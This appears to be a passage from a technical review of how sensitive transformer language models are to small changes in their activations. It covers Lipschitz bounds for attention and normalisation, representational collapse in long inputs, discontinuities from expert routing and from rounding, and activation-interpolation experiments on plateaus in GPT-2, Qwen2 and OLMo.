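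Castin and colleagues use a sequence of this type to show that √n growth is unavoidable in the worst case. They place one token at Ru and all the others at −Ru, where u is a direction that A maps to a negative multiple of itself. The tokens at −Ru then attend almost entirely to the one at Ru. The construction works for sequences of up to about exp(2γR²) tokens, where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. They found that γR² is on the order of 100 to 1,000 in trained BERT (an older Google language model) and GPT-2, so this limit exceeds any practical sequence length.

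For the function F_c(h) with h at the last position of a prompt, the dependence on n disappears. Only one activation moves, and no later position attends to it. An intermediate step in the proof of Castin and colleagues then bounds the derivative of the head's output by

‖V‖ (1 + 2‖A‖R²).

A longer text does not raise this upper bound. The √n matters if the activation is at an early position that many later positions attend to, or if the activations differ at every position, as when comparing two texts.

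### When sequences or activations become very large

A bound that grows with n is useless if n is unlimited. For that case Castin and colleagues report a bound without n, which follows from earlier work by Geshkovski and colleagues:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

This bound is far worse for realistic inputs because it grows exponentially in R². Castin and colleagues show that it cannot be improved much. Their example has one distinct token and a very large number of identical tokens. The distinct token's score is high enough to offset the number of identical tokens, so each identical token gives half its attention to the distinct token and half to the identical ones. The example combines both sources of sensitivity, because each identical token is at a tie and all of them attend to the same distinct token. But the example needs about exp(2γR²) tokens. Even with γR² = 100, that is about 10⁸⁷,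 so the exponential growth is not a concern for actual language models.

Castin and colleagues also study the case where n stays fixed and all activations become longer. Multiplying every activation by R multiplies every score by R². As R grows, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, unless two tokens tie exactly for the highest score. The variance then vanishes, and the bound becomes ‖V‖√n, which doesn't depend on R. Sequences with exact ties have measure zero, so a randomly chosen sequence would practically never contain one.

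Ties still matter for long activations. At any finite R, the weights change rapidly wherever the score gap lies between about −2 and +2. Relative to the length of the activations, this zone narrows in proportion to 1/R², while the slope inside it grows in proportion to R². Longer activations therefore make attention flatter over most of the space and steeper in thin zones between the flat parts. Whether such zones explain the boundaries found in trained models is an experimental question. Castin and colleagues regard the infinite-R limit as an oversimplified model, since real heads usually give noticeable weight to more than one token.

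### Measurements in trained models

A worst-case bound can be far above what occurs on ordinary inputs, so Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and on news texts. For each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten passages, ran the model, and recorded the activations just before an attention block. For 100 tokens of 768 dimensions, the block's Jacobian has almost six billion entries, so they estimated its norm without computing the full matrix. They did this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the block stretches most.

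In BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, the constant grew approximately like n^(1/4). From 2 to 100 tokens, that is an increase by a factor of about 2.7, compared with about 7 for √n growth. Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs on which the constant did grow like √n. For BERT, the constructed activations had about the same norm as real ones. For the random GPT-2, they needed a norm of 100, compared with 27.7 on real text.

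In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than √n even on ordinary text. This does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed R. Castin and colleagues attribute the faster growth to the model's learned position embeddings, which make the length of the normalised activations depend on the length of the text. The mild n^(1/4) rate is therefore not established for the trained GPT-2, which Heimersheim and Mendel used for their perturbation experiments. Passages of at most 100 tokens are also short by current standards.

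Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on ViT-L, a transformer that classifies images and treats 196 patches of each image as tokens. On 5,000 photographs, the bound was closer to the true norm of the attention Jacobian than earlier bounds were, across all layers and heads. Their formula can grow linearly with n, which is faster than √n, but it was tighter here because it uses the actual attention weights, which earlier bounds left out. For the derivative of softmax alone, the average relative error was 3.5%, compared with 85% for the best previous estimate.

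They also trained image classifiers with a penalty on this quantity, which pushes each head away from partial ties and towards either attending to a single token or spreading its attention evenly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the penalty considerably reduced the norm of the whole model's Jacobian. Accuracy rose from 13.1% to 18.9% against a fairly strong attack, which may change each pixel by up to 4/255, but fell from 91.1% to 88.8% on unaltered images. We take this as moderate evidence that partial ties contribute to sensitivity in trained transformers. The evidence comes from image models, and the penalty may also have changed other things about the networks.

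### How normalisation responds to a small move

RMSNorm divides an activation by its root mean square. Leaving aside the learned gain, which multiplies each coordinate of the result by a constant, it computes

N(h) = h/ρ, with ρ = √(‖h‖²/d + ε),

where d is the number of dimensions and ε is a small positive constant. If we move h by a small vector v, then ρ changes by approximately (h · v)/(dρ), and the output changes by approximately

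v/ρ − h(h · v)/(dρ³).

When ε is negligible, ρ = ‖h‖/√d, and this simplifies to

(√d/‖h‖) · (v − ĥ(ĥ · v)),

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the part of v at right angles to h. A move along the activation therefore has no effect, while a move across it is multiplied by √d/‖h‖.

The normalised activation N(h) always has length √d, so it depends only on the direction of h. A small move v perpendicular to h turns h by about ‖v‖/‖h‖ radians, and the output moves by √d times that angle. With d = 4,096, √d is 64, so a perpendicular move of length 0.1 shifts the output by 0.064 when ‖h‖ = 100, but by about 6.4 when ‖h‖ = 1. The effects differ because the same Euclidean distance is a thousandth of the activation's length in the first case and a tenth in the second.

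Without ε, the factor √d/‖h‖ would grow without limit as h approaches zero. Including ε makes the factor for small moves perpendicular to h exactly 1/ρ, which cannot exceed 1/√ε. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and a gain of 1, this cap is about 316. At ‖h‖ = 1, ε hardly matters, since the factor is 63 instead of 64, but at ‖h‖ = 0.1 the factor is about 280 instead of 640. A learned gain can multiply the cap by at most its largest coordinate in absolute value. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) relies on the same fact when it assigns normalisation a finite Lipschitz constant "because ε > 0".

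LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then rescales in the same way. This adds one more direction in which moving the input doesn't change the output, namely adding the same number to every coordinate. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound on LayerNorm's Jacobian in which the standard deviation, again with ε inside it, replaces ρ.

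Normalisation ignores one or two directions, which makes little difference for a typical move. On average, a random move in 4,096 dimensions has only 1/4,096 of its squared length along h. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, tested a related question in randomly initialised networks with 256 dimensions. She placed a normalisation step directly on the residual stream and measured effective rank, which expresses how many directions a network's Jacobian preserves. Ignoring the direction of h reduced effective rank by at most 0.4% of the full rank, about as expected for one direction in 256. In practice, the important part of normalisation is the factor √d/‖h‖.

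Very small inputs to normalisation occur in trained models. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) reports unusually low root mean squares for some tokens, such as the first token in the sequence at certain layers of the language model OLMo-2, and limits the factor 1/ρ for this reason. OLMo-2 also normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, so a small input to normalisation does not necessarily mean that the residual stream is small.

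### Why h and 2h are not interchangeable

In most current transformers, each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. Normalisation discards length, so h and 2h lead to the same vector N(h) (apart from the tiny effect of ε), and the block computes the same update u for both. If the block is attention, other positions also receive the same keys and values from either activation. This does not mean that the whole model treats h and 2h alike.

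But the model adds u to the original activation, not to the normalised copy, so the residual stream becomes h + u in one case and 2h + u in the other. These generally point in different directions. For example, if h = (10, 0) and u = (0, 10), then h + u = (10, 10) lies at 45 degrees to h, while 2h + u = (20, 10) lies at about 27 degrees. The next block can then compute different updates, so F_c(h) and F_c(2h) may differ even though the first block after the activation computes the same u for both.

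The one exception is when only the final normalisation and the matrix that produces next-token scores remain to be applied, in which case h and 2h lead to the same prediction. At earlier layers, length matters because the same update changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

For a small move v, the output of a block together with its residual connection changes by approximately

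v + (√d/‖h‖) · J(v − ĥ(ĥ · v)),

where J is the Jacobian of the attention or MLP computation after normalisation. The first term carries the whole move forward unchanged, including the part along h. The second term contains the block's own response, which is weaker for longer activations. A straight-line move that changes the length of h therefore also changes the influence of every later block, which rotation avoids.

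The original transformer added each block's update to the residual stream and then normalised the sum, which resets the stream's length after every block. Castin and colleagues note that the alternative described above is now more common.

### Activations grow longer with depth

Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer because the model keeps adding updates to the residual stream without rescaling it. In Everett's simple account of networks at initialisation, each block receives an input of standard size and so adds an output of roughly constant length, nearly at right angles to the existing vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream's length then grows roughly like the square root of the number of blocks. For example, a stream that starts with length 1 and receives updates of length 1 has length of about 2 after three blocks and about 10 after 99.

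Trained models need not follow this rule, since updates can align with the residual stream or oppose it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the stream's length should still grow unless the updates systematically oppose it. In its experiments, the stream in standard models reached lengths up to 120 times those in otherwise comparable models designed to prevent the growth. It also notes that normalisation removes the stream's length at each position from a block's input, so the block can match the size of its update to the stream only on average. The update therefore has more influence than usual at positions where the stream is unusually short, and less where it is unusually long.

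As activations grow longer, a sideways move of the same size turns them less. If activations have length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, a sideways move of 1 turns the first by about 6 degrees and the second by about 0.6 degrees. Other things being equal, the later block's own response to that move is ten times weaker. A Euclidean radius found at one layer therefore can't be used at another without at least dividing by the length of the activations.

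Everett links the same mechanism to the finding that researchers can often remove single deep layers from trained language models with little loss of performance. As the stream grows, each block's contribution to the Jacobian shrinks relative to that of the unchanged copy, and the whole block comes closer to doing nothing. Small moves in late activations would then have less effect. However, her main experiments only suggest this, because they use networks at initialisation and measure the rank of the Jacobian instead of responses to particular moves.

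### How normalisation limits attention

Normalisation also removes the condition that makes attention non-Lipschitz. In their proof, Kim and colleagues place one token at zero and let the others grow without limit. Except for vectors so short that ε matters, RMSNorm gives every vector length √d (if the gain is 1), so neither can happen. With a learned gain, the outputs lie on a fixed ellipsoid. Castin and colleagues observe that R then depends only on the model's parameters, not on the text. R also doesn't depend on what an experimenter inserts, so the bound covers synthetic activations too. Their measurement of 27.7 for the randomly initialised GPT-2 is consistent with this, since the model has 768 dimensions and √768 is about 27.7.

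For sequences of a fixed length, normalisation followed by attention therefore has a Lipschitz constant. Ties remain possible, because a query can be at right angles to the difference between two keys. But normalisation limits how far apart two keys or two values can be, which limits how quickly the output can change near a tie.

Normalisation can also undo stretching by earlier steps. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls it a "folding" that counteracts the stretching in attention and MLPs. If an earlier step makes both the activation and a perturbation ten times longer, the next normalisation divides both by ten. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) proves a result of this kind for models that normalise after adding the attention update. As the update becomes very large, the derivative of the normalised sum stays bounded, because the sum and its derivative grow together. The more common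 design normalises only the copy that each block reads, so the stretched perturbation stays in the residual stream until the final normalisation.

The resulting constants are finite but large. Suppose that ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1 for a head that receives vectors of length 27.7. For 100 tokens, the bound of Castin and colleagues is then about 13,000, and multiplying it by 316, the most that normalisation can amplify a move, gives more than 4 million. For a move at the last position alone, the bound is about 1,500 before normalisation. If the activation there has length 100, normalisation multiplies small moves by only 0.28, which lowers the bound to about 430. This would guarantee that moves of up to about 0.002 change the head's output by no more than 1, whereas two typical activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small are about 50 apart. The guarantee also covers only a single head, before later layers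 compound the change.

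## Proofs about the whole network: depth, long inputs and hard choices

### How the constants multiply

If one block has a Lipschitz constant of K₁ and the next has K₂, a move of length r can grow to at most K₁r after the first block and K₂K₁r after the second. The product of all the constants bounds how much the whole stack can stretch a move. If each of 32 blocks has a constant of 1.5, the bound is 1.5³², or about 430,000. This guarantees that the output changes by no more than 1 only if the move is shorter than about 0.0000023. The network is still continuous, but the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful, since typical early-layer activations in GPT-2 small are more than 20 million times that distance apart.

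A constant of 1.5 is a modest assumption. The residual connection adds a block's input to its update, so if the update has a constant of k, the block can stretch a move by a factor of up to 1 + k. If the update changes by at most half the length of each move, this bound is already 1.5.

The product is an upper bound, and the true constant can be far smaller. One reason is that successive blocks may stretch different directions. Suppose activations have two coordinates, odd-numbered blocks multiply the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and even-numbered blocks do the reverse. Every block has a constant of 1.5, so the bound for 32 blocks is again 430,000. But each pair of consecutive blocks multiplies both coordinates by 0.75, so the whole stack shrinks every move to about 1% of its length.

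An update can also partly cancel the copied activation. If a block adds −0.5h to h, it halves any change in h, but the sum 1 + k still gives 1.5. An activation that passes through the steepest point of one block may also be far from the steepest point of the next. Computing the exact constant would avoid these problems, but it is computationally hard, so researchers usually use upper bounds.

### Transformers trained to have a small constant

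Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture and the training procedure to keep the product small. They made four main changes:

- They removed normalisation, and replaced the residual sum x + block(x) with the weighted average (N−1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x), where N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does the average, whereas the ordinary sum could double a move at every layer.
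- They divided attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d. With a further factor of 1/3, this gives attention a constant of at most 1, provided that its inputs have a root mean square of at most 1.
- They divided GELU by its steepest slope, about 1.13.
- After every training step, they limited how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

They then computed the bound from the weights. The constant of attention depends on the size of its inputs, so they first bounded how large the activations can become at each layer. If a block has a constant of K, the weighted average multiplies the running bound by 1 − 1/N + K/N. With N = 12, this factor is 1 for K = 1 and 2 for K = 13. The bound therefore grows at every block whose constant is above 1.

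A 2-million-parameter model with a constant below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's texts. Its validation loss was better than that of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that nobody may have tuned the baseline carefully. On web text, a model of 145 million parameters had to give up much more:

| Model | Provable constant | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
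| Tightest limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit, trained on four times as many tokens | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Standard transformer | None | 39.4% |

The constant of 10 gives a useful guarantee that moving the embeddings by 0.1 changes the output by at most 1. Newhouse and colleagues measure a move by its largest root mean square at any token position, and cap the embeddings at 1 on this measure. But the model with this constant predicted little more than half as many tokens correctly as the standard one. For the model of ordinary quality, the same limit on the output is guaranteed only for moves of up to 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this guarantee does not cover any move that such arithmetic can represent.

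The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer, so the model was far from its worst case. But small activations do not rule out places where a small change in input causes a large change in output.

A small constant also doesn't by itself make a classifier's choices more stable. Dividing the final scores by L divides the constant by L without changing which class the classifier selects. But it also divides the gap between the two highest scores by L, so a move of the same size can still reverse their order. Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers that were both right about 45% of the time, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. The one with the smaller bound kept its accuracy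 under larger adversarial changes to the images.

### When long inputs converge

The guarantees above fail because they allow small differences to grow too much. In long inputs, small differences can shrink instead, because one token usually has less influence on an attention head's average when that average covers many tokens.

For example, suppose that a head gives equal weight to every token, and that the tokens "1" and "0" have values 1 and 0. One sequence has n − 1 ones followed by a zero, and another has the same ones followed by two zeros. With n = 10, the head outputs 0.900 for the first sequence and 0.818 for the second. With n = 2,000, the outputs are 0.9995 and 0.9990. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, can represent only multiples of 1/256 just below 1, so it rounds both outputs to exactly 1.

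*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this, called representational collapse. The paper compares a sequence with a copy in which the last token appears twice, and shows that the final-layer activations at the last position become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. The extra token's share of the attention shrinks towards zero, and the other attention weights hardly change. The last tokens are identical, so the residual connection adds no difference. The same reasoning applies to each subsequent layer.

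Limited precision rounds a tiny difference between the two activations to zero, but with exact arithmetic they could remain distinct at every length. The theorem is therefore compatible with proofs that distinct prompts practically never share an activation.

The proof assumes that token vectors are bounded and that the effect of positional encoding, which represents where tokens are, fades to zero with distance. The second assumption is strong. Adding a token moves every earlier token one place further from the end. If this changed the attention scores from 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the absolute changes in the attention weights would sum to about 0.92 at any length, and the proof would fail. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* argues that the assumption does not hold in standard language models.

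Measurements in Google's open model Gemma 7B nevertheless show the predicted trend. Barbero and colleagues asked it to count the 1s in a sequence of 1s, and compared the last-layer activations with those for a sequence with one more 1. The difference was near the limit of numerical precision at a length of about 50. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly as the sequence grew. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart.

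They also tested Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a sequence of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" incorrectly once the sequence was about 300 digits long. It did much better when asked for the first digit of a zero followed by ones. It also did better when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be 1, or when the digits alternated. In counting tasks, errors grew quickly with length, and the most common answer was 100, which suggests that the model was estimating instead of counting. These failures are weaker evidence for collapse than the Gemma measurements, because the researchers couldn't inspect Gemini's activations. The copying task also doesn't match the theorem, which concerns a repeated last token.

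To explain why the first digit was easier, Barbero and colleagues count the routes by which information can reach the last position. In a three-layer model, information from a token ten positions before the end has 66 possible routes through the intermediate positions, while the last token has only one. They bound the model's sensitivity to a token by adding up the products of attention weights along its routes. However, they treat the attention weights as fixed, which ignores how sharply attention can change when scores are nearly tied, so this is not a true upper bound.

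### Continuity in the number of changed tokens

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* proves a more general theorem. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that if two prompts have the same length, end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, their next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. δ depends on the model and on ε but not on the length of the prompts. If δ were 0.001, replacing any 100 tokens other than the last in a 100,000-token prompt would change the probabilities by at most ε.

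The proof requires positional encodings to be bounded but does not require them to fade with distance, so it covers the sinusoidal and rotary encodings that many models use. Bounded vectors lead to bounded attention scores, so no token can receive more than a fixed multiple of another token's attention weight. If that multiple is 50, 1% of the tokens could receive about a third of the attention, but 0.01% could receive at most about 0.5%.

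Causal attention complicates this, because changing the first token may greatly alter the next few positions, which have little else to attend to. The proof shows that only a small fraction of positions can change much, so the next layer again receives two sequences that agree almost everywhere.

This has a consequence that the paper calls isolation. A model eventually learns an infinite sequence if, from some position on, it always gives the correct next token the highest probability, by a margin that doesn't shrink with length. A model that eventually learns the all-zero sequence can't also learn the sequence with ones only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the two differ in a fraction of positions that approaches zero, even though they differ infinitely often. No single model can learn every periodic sequence either, because a sequence with a single 1 in every k positions differs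 from all zeros in only 1/k of them. For any finite set of periodic sequences, some model can learn all of them.

The theorem does not apply if the margin may shrink, if attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length, or if the model writes out a number of reasoning steps that grows with the input. It also gives no value for δ. If δ were 10⁻⁹, the theorem would have no consequences for prompts of realistic length.

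*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* tests experimentally whether δ is large enough to matter. In one experiment, the researchers randomly replaced some of the 190 zeros in a prompt. With one zero replaced, every model still predicted the same next token in all 100 trials. This is weak evidence, since a person would probably also answer 0. Replacements near the end had the largest effect and early ones almost none, which does not fit well with the route-counting argument. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour recent tokens during training, which may explain this pattern.

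Another experiment used 100 short Python functions, each with and without a one-token syntax error, so the correct answer differed within each pair. Llama 3 8B Instruct responded differently in 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 in none. Among Gemma 3 models, larger ones were more sensitive. This is a better test, but a model could fail because it is bad at finding syntax errors, so we would not confidently attribute the failures to continuity.

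### What later work found about collapse

Trained models seem to limit this mixing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention but carry little meaning. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B directs almost 80% of its attention to the marker that opens the sequence. In one head of Gemma 7B that the paper examines, this marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The head can therefore leave an activation nearly unchanged when the input contains nothing relevant to it.

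Changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", affected other positions much more when the opening marker was removed. Sinks therefore make activations less sensitive to other tokens and help keep activations at different positions distinct. However, removing the marker puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, which may explain part of the effect.

*Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct Wikipedia passages from a single last-token activation at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. A standard measure of word overlap fell from about 0.60 for passages of 8 tokens to about 0.36 for 64 tokens, while the decoders recovered the general topic much better. With a smaller Llama model, overlap was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens. One activation of a long text thus appears to retain the subject better than the exact wording. However, a decoder's failure to recover the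 wording does not prove that the activation lacks it, and the model can still use attention to retrieve it from other positions.

Meyer and colleagues prove a related limit on how many question–answer pairs one can teach a fixed transformer by placing text or vectors in front of the question. Beyond some number of pairs, the share of possible answer combinations that these prefixes can produce falls exponentially, however long the prefixes are. That number depends on the model's weights and the size of the token vectors, and may be far larger than anyone would try in practice.

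### Steps that are not continuous

Everything so far assumes that each step of the computation is continuous. Three common steps are not.

**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with several alternative MLPs, called experts. A small router scores each expert for the current activation, and the model runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Suppose k = 2 and the scores are 2.0 for expert A, 1.001 for B and 1.000 for C. If softmax over the two selected scores determines the weights, A gets about 0.73 and B about 0.27. A tiny change in the activation that raises C's score above B's replaces 0.27 times B's output with 0.27 times C's. If those outputs are 10 and −10, the layer's output jumps by about 5.4, however small the change in the activation is.

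In a model that routes each input to its top-scoring experts, the downstream function is discontinuous wherever two experts tie for the last selected place and have different outputs. At a ReLU boundary, by contrast, only the slope jumps. The continuity argument still holds away from the routing boundaries.

**Token choice.** The next-token probabilities depend continuously on the activation, but generating text requires choosing one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable one, so when the top two are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in the activation can change which token is picked.

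*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question twice on different hardware configurations. The two answers were identical up to a certain word. For that word, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first answer therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have".

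The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores before softmax (the logits). "Know" led by about 0.125 in the first run and was nearly tied in the second. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so if the scores lay in that range, one rounding step would explain the whole change.

After the swap, the two runs have different contexts. If the preceding word was "I", one text might continue with "that" and the other with "to", and every later token attends to these differences. The guarantee for a fixed context no longer applies, and neither does the theorem about changing a small fraction of tokens, because it requires the last tokens to be the same.

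**Rounding** replaces each result with the nearest number that the computer's format can represent. This is a step function, so two values on the same step become identical, while two values on either side of an edge end up a full step apart, however close they were.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, which has steps of about 0.0078 near 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, the total stays at 1 because each is less than half a step. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast GPU programs, the order of additions depends on the shape of the computation. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how many other prompts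 the system processes with it.

### How often rounding changes the text

Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, diverged on over 90% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH500. In 32-bit arithmetic, they diverged on only 2.2%. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of this model's accuracy across the combinations was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

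Individual tokens rarely change. *MarginGate* (2026) compared different batch sizes in five open-weight models and found that the chosen token differed in 0.3–1.3% of steps, counting only steps where the outputs had not already diverged. These rates are consistent with the high rates for whole answers, because one changed token is enough to make an answer differ. If changes were independent, an answer of 500 tokens would remain identical about 22% of the time at a rate of 0.3% and about 0.1% of the time at 1.3%.

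A larger batch does not necessarily make divergence more likely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. The output changed only in a batch of 8 identical prompts, starting at token 58, and not in batches of 32 or 128.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts led to different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. The error accumulated over 22 layers did not distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it stayed the same. The most important factor was the gap between the two highest scores, relative to the part of the error that changed that gap. Two pairs of activations can therefore be equally close even though only one pair leads to the same token. To find out whether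 a small move changes what a network computes, researchers should compare probabilities or scores rather than generated text, because choosing a token adds a threshold.

Rounding disturbs the activations in every layer, yet *MarginGate* found that at least 98.7% of tokens stayed the same. If trained models amplified ordinary disturbances by anything like the factors in the worst-case Lipschitz bounds, rounding alone would make their output useless. But rounding errors are not chosen to lie in the steepest directions, so they are a poor guide to the possible effect of a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

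## Experiments that move an activation step by step

Worst-case bounds guarantee little because they must hold for every activation and every direction. Experimenters can instead move one activation step by step along a path and measure how much the output changes. At each step, they use activation patching to replace the original activation, at one layer and position, with the next point on the path. The measurements give a curve of output change against distance moved.

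If the downstream function had the same Jacobian J everywhere, moving a distance t along a unit vector v would change the output by t‖Jv‖, and the curve would be a straight line. A plateau appears as a stretch where the curve rises much more slowly than elsewhere, and a plateau boundary appears as a short, steep stretch.

The path can start at one activation and head in a random direction, or it can connect the activations of two prompts. A straight path between two activations of equal length passes closer to the origin than either of them. If they are at right angles, the midpoint has 71% of their length, and the direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. Normalisation makes later layers respond to direction, so the faster turning alone can make the middle of a curve somewhat steeper. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly at right angles, so high dimension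 does not by itself prevent this shortening, although Janiak and colleagues argue that it keeps most interpolated points close to the original length. *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) avoids the problem by rotating the direction at an even rate while changing the length evenly from one endpoint's to the other's.

### Random moves in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel ran the model on 10-token passages of web text and replaced the residual stream at the last position, just before the second layer. They compared natural starting activations with synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution. They rotated each starting activation in random directions and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities.

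For natural activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The random activations had no such flat stretch. The natural activations in this comparison seem to have come from other texts, so a better fit with the surrounding context probably does not explain the difference.

A rotation of 40 degrees moves an activation by 2 sin 20°, or 0.68 times its length. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report a typical length of about 56 at the same place in the same model, so the rotation moves the activation by about 38. They also found that two natural activations are about 40 apart on average. A natural activation can therefore move almost that far with little effect on the output, if the direction is random.

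In 768 dimensions, a random move of length 38 typically has a component of only about 38/√768, or 1.4, along any one direction chosen in advance. Suppose the output changes greatly when the activation moves by more than 3 along one particular direction, and is unaffected by all other movement. Random moves of length 38 would then rarely change the output, but a move of just over 3 along that direction would change it greatly. The 40-degree plateau is therefore not the kind of radius the continuity argument provides, which has to hold in every direction.

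The contrast with random activations is more informative than the angle itself, because both kinds of starting point were moved at random. Heimersheim and Mendel cautioned that the result may have trivial explanations and might only mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

KL divergence also makes curves look flatter at the start. Giglemiani and colleagues found that it produces a step-like curve even when they perturb the final activation just before the matrix that computes next-token scores, where no later layers could create a plateau. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a path steadily lowers the first token's lead in score from 5 to −5. The KL divergence is 0.06 after a quarter of the path, 0.65 after half and 4.9 at the end. The first quarter therefore produces about 1% of the final divergence, although the scores change at a constant rate. Heimersheim and Mendel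 report that natural activations still resist random moves better when they measure the change by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity in a late layer, so KL divergence does not explain the whole effect.

Giglemiani and colleagues report that when the change in output is measured by Euclidean distance, the curve before the jump rises in a straight line, with a slope that varies between activations. On paths from one natural activation towards another in GPT-2 small, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value for about 12 units on average, and the curve was steepest after about 21 units. A fixed local map would produce a constant slope, so activations along the first part of such a path may respond similarly to further movement in that direction, as well as having similar outputs. But the curve alone can't establish this, because the output could change direction while its distance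 from the starting output kept growing at the same rate.

### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak and colleagues used interpolation to test whether plateaus occur in larger models. For two prompts with activations A and B at the last position after the first layer, they computed

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

for 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. F is the activation after the last layer, in the context of the first prompt. They then plotted d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1 for every pair.

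The first test used six pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. For three pairs judged dissimilar, the curve was flat near both ends with a sharp jump in between. One of these pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", for which the model's top predictions are "quiet" and "a". The difference between the two predicted words' scores changed much like d(α), so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. For three similar pairs, the curves were close to straight.

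The division into similar and dissimilar is loose. Two prompts about picking up the phone "to call her" and "to call him" count as dissimilar, while two about students flipping through "pages of" and "pages in" count as similar. The grouping seems to depend more on which words are likely to come next than on what the prompts mean.

In the main experiment, Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token excerpts from English books. They tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the median curve was sharper for larger models. A median curve can become sharper merely because the jumps of different pairs move to the same place, so they also recorded the steepest slope of each curve. The median of these slopes also increased with model size.

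The jump also became steeper as OLMo trained on more text, and randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves. This is good evidence that models learn the jumps and that the architecture alone doesn't produce them. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger one.

To visualise the regions, Janiak and colleagues took flat slices through three natural activations of OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how closely its output matched the outputs of the three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed, they formed solid patches with increasingly sharp borders, and in some slices a patch appeared to split in two. Each of the three colours comes from a run in a different prompt's context, so the pictures overlay three downstream functions and do not show the regions of any single one.

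Most of these results concern activations after the first layer. Replacing the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump near the middle. The curves may be smoother partly because fewer layers remain after that point.

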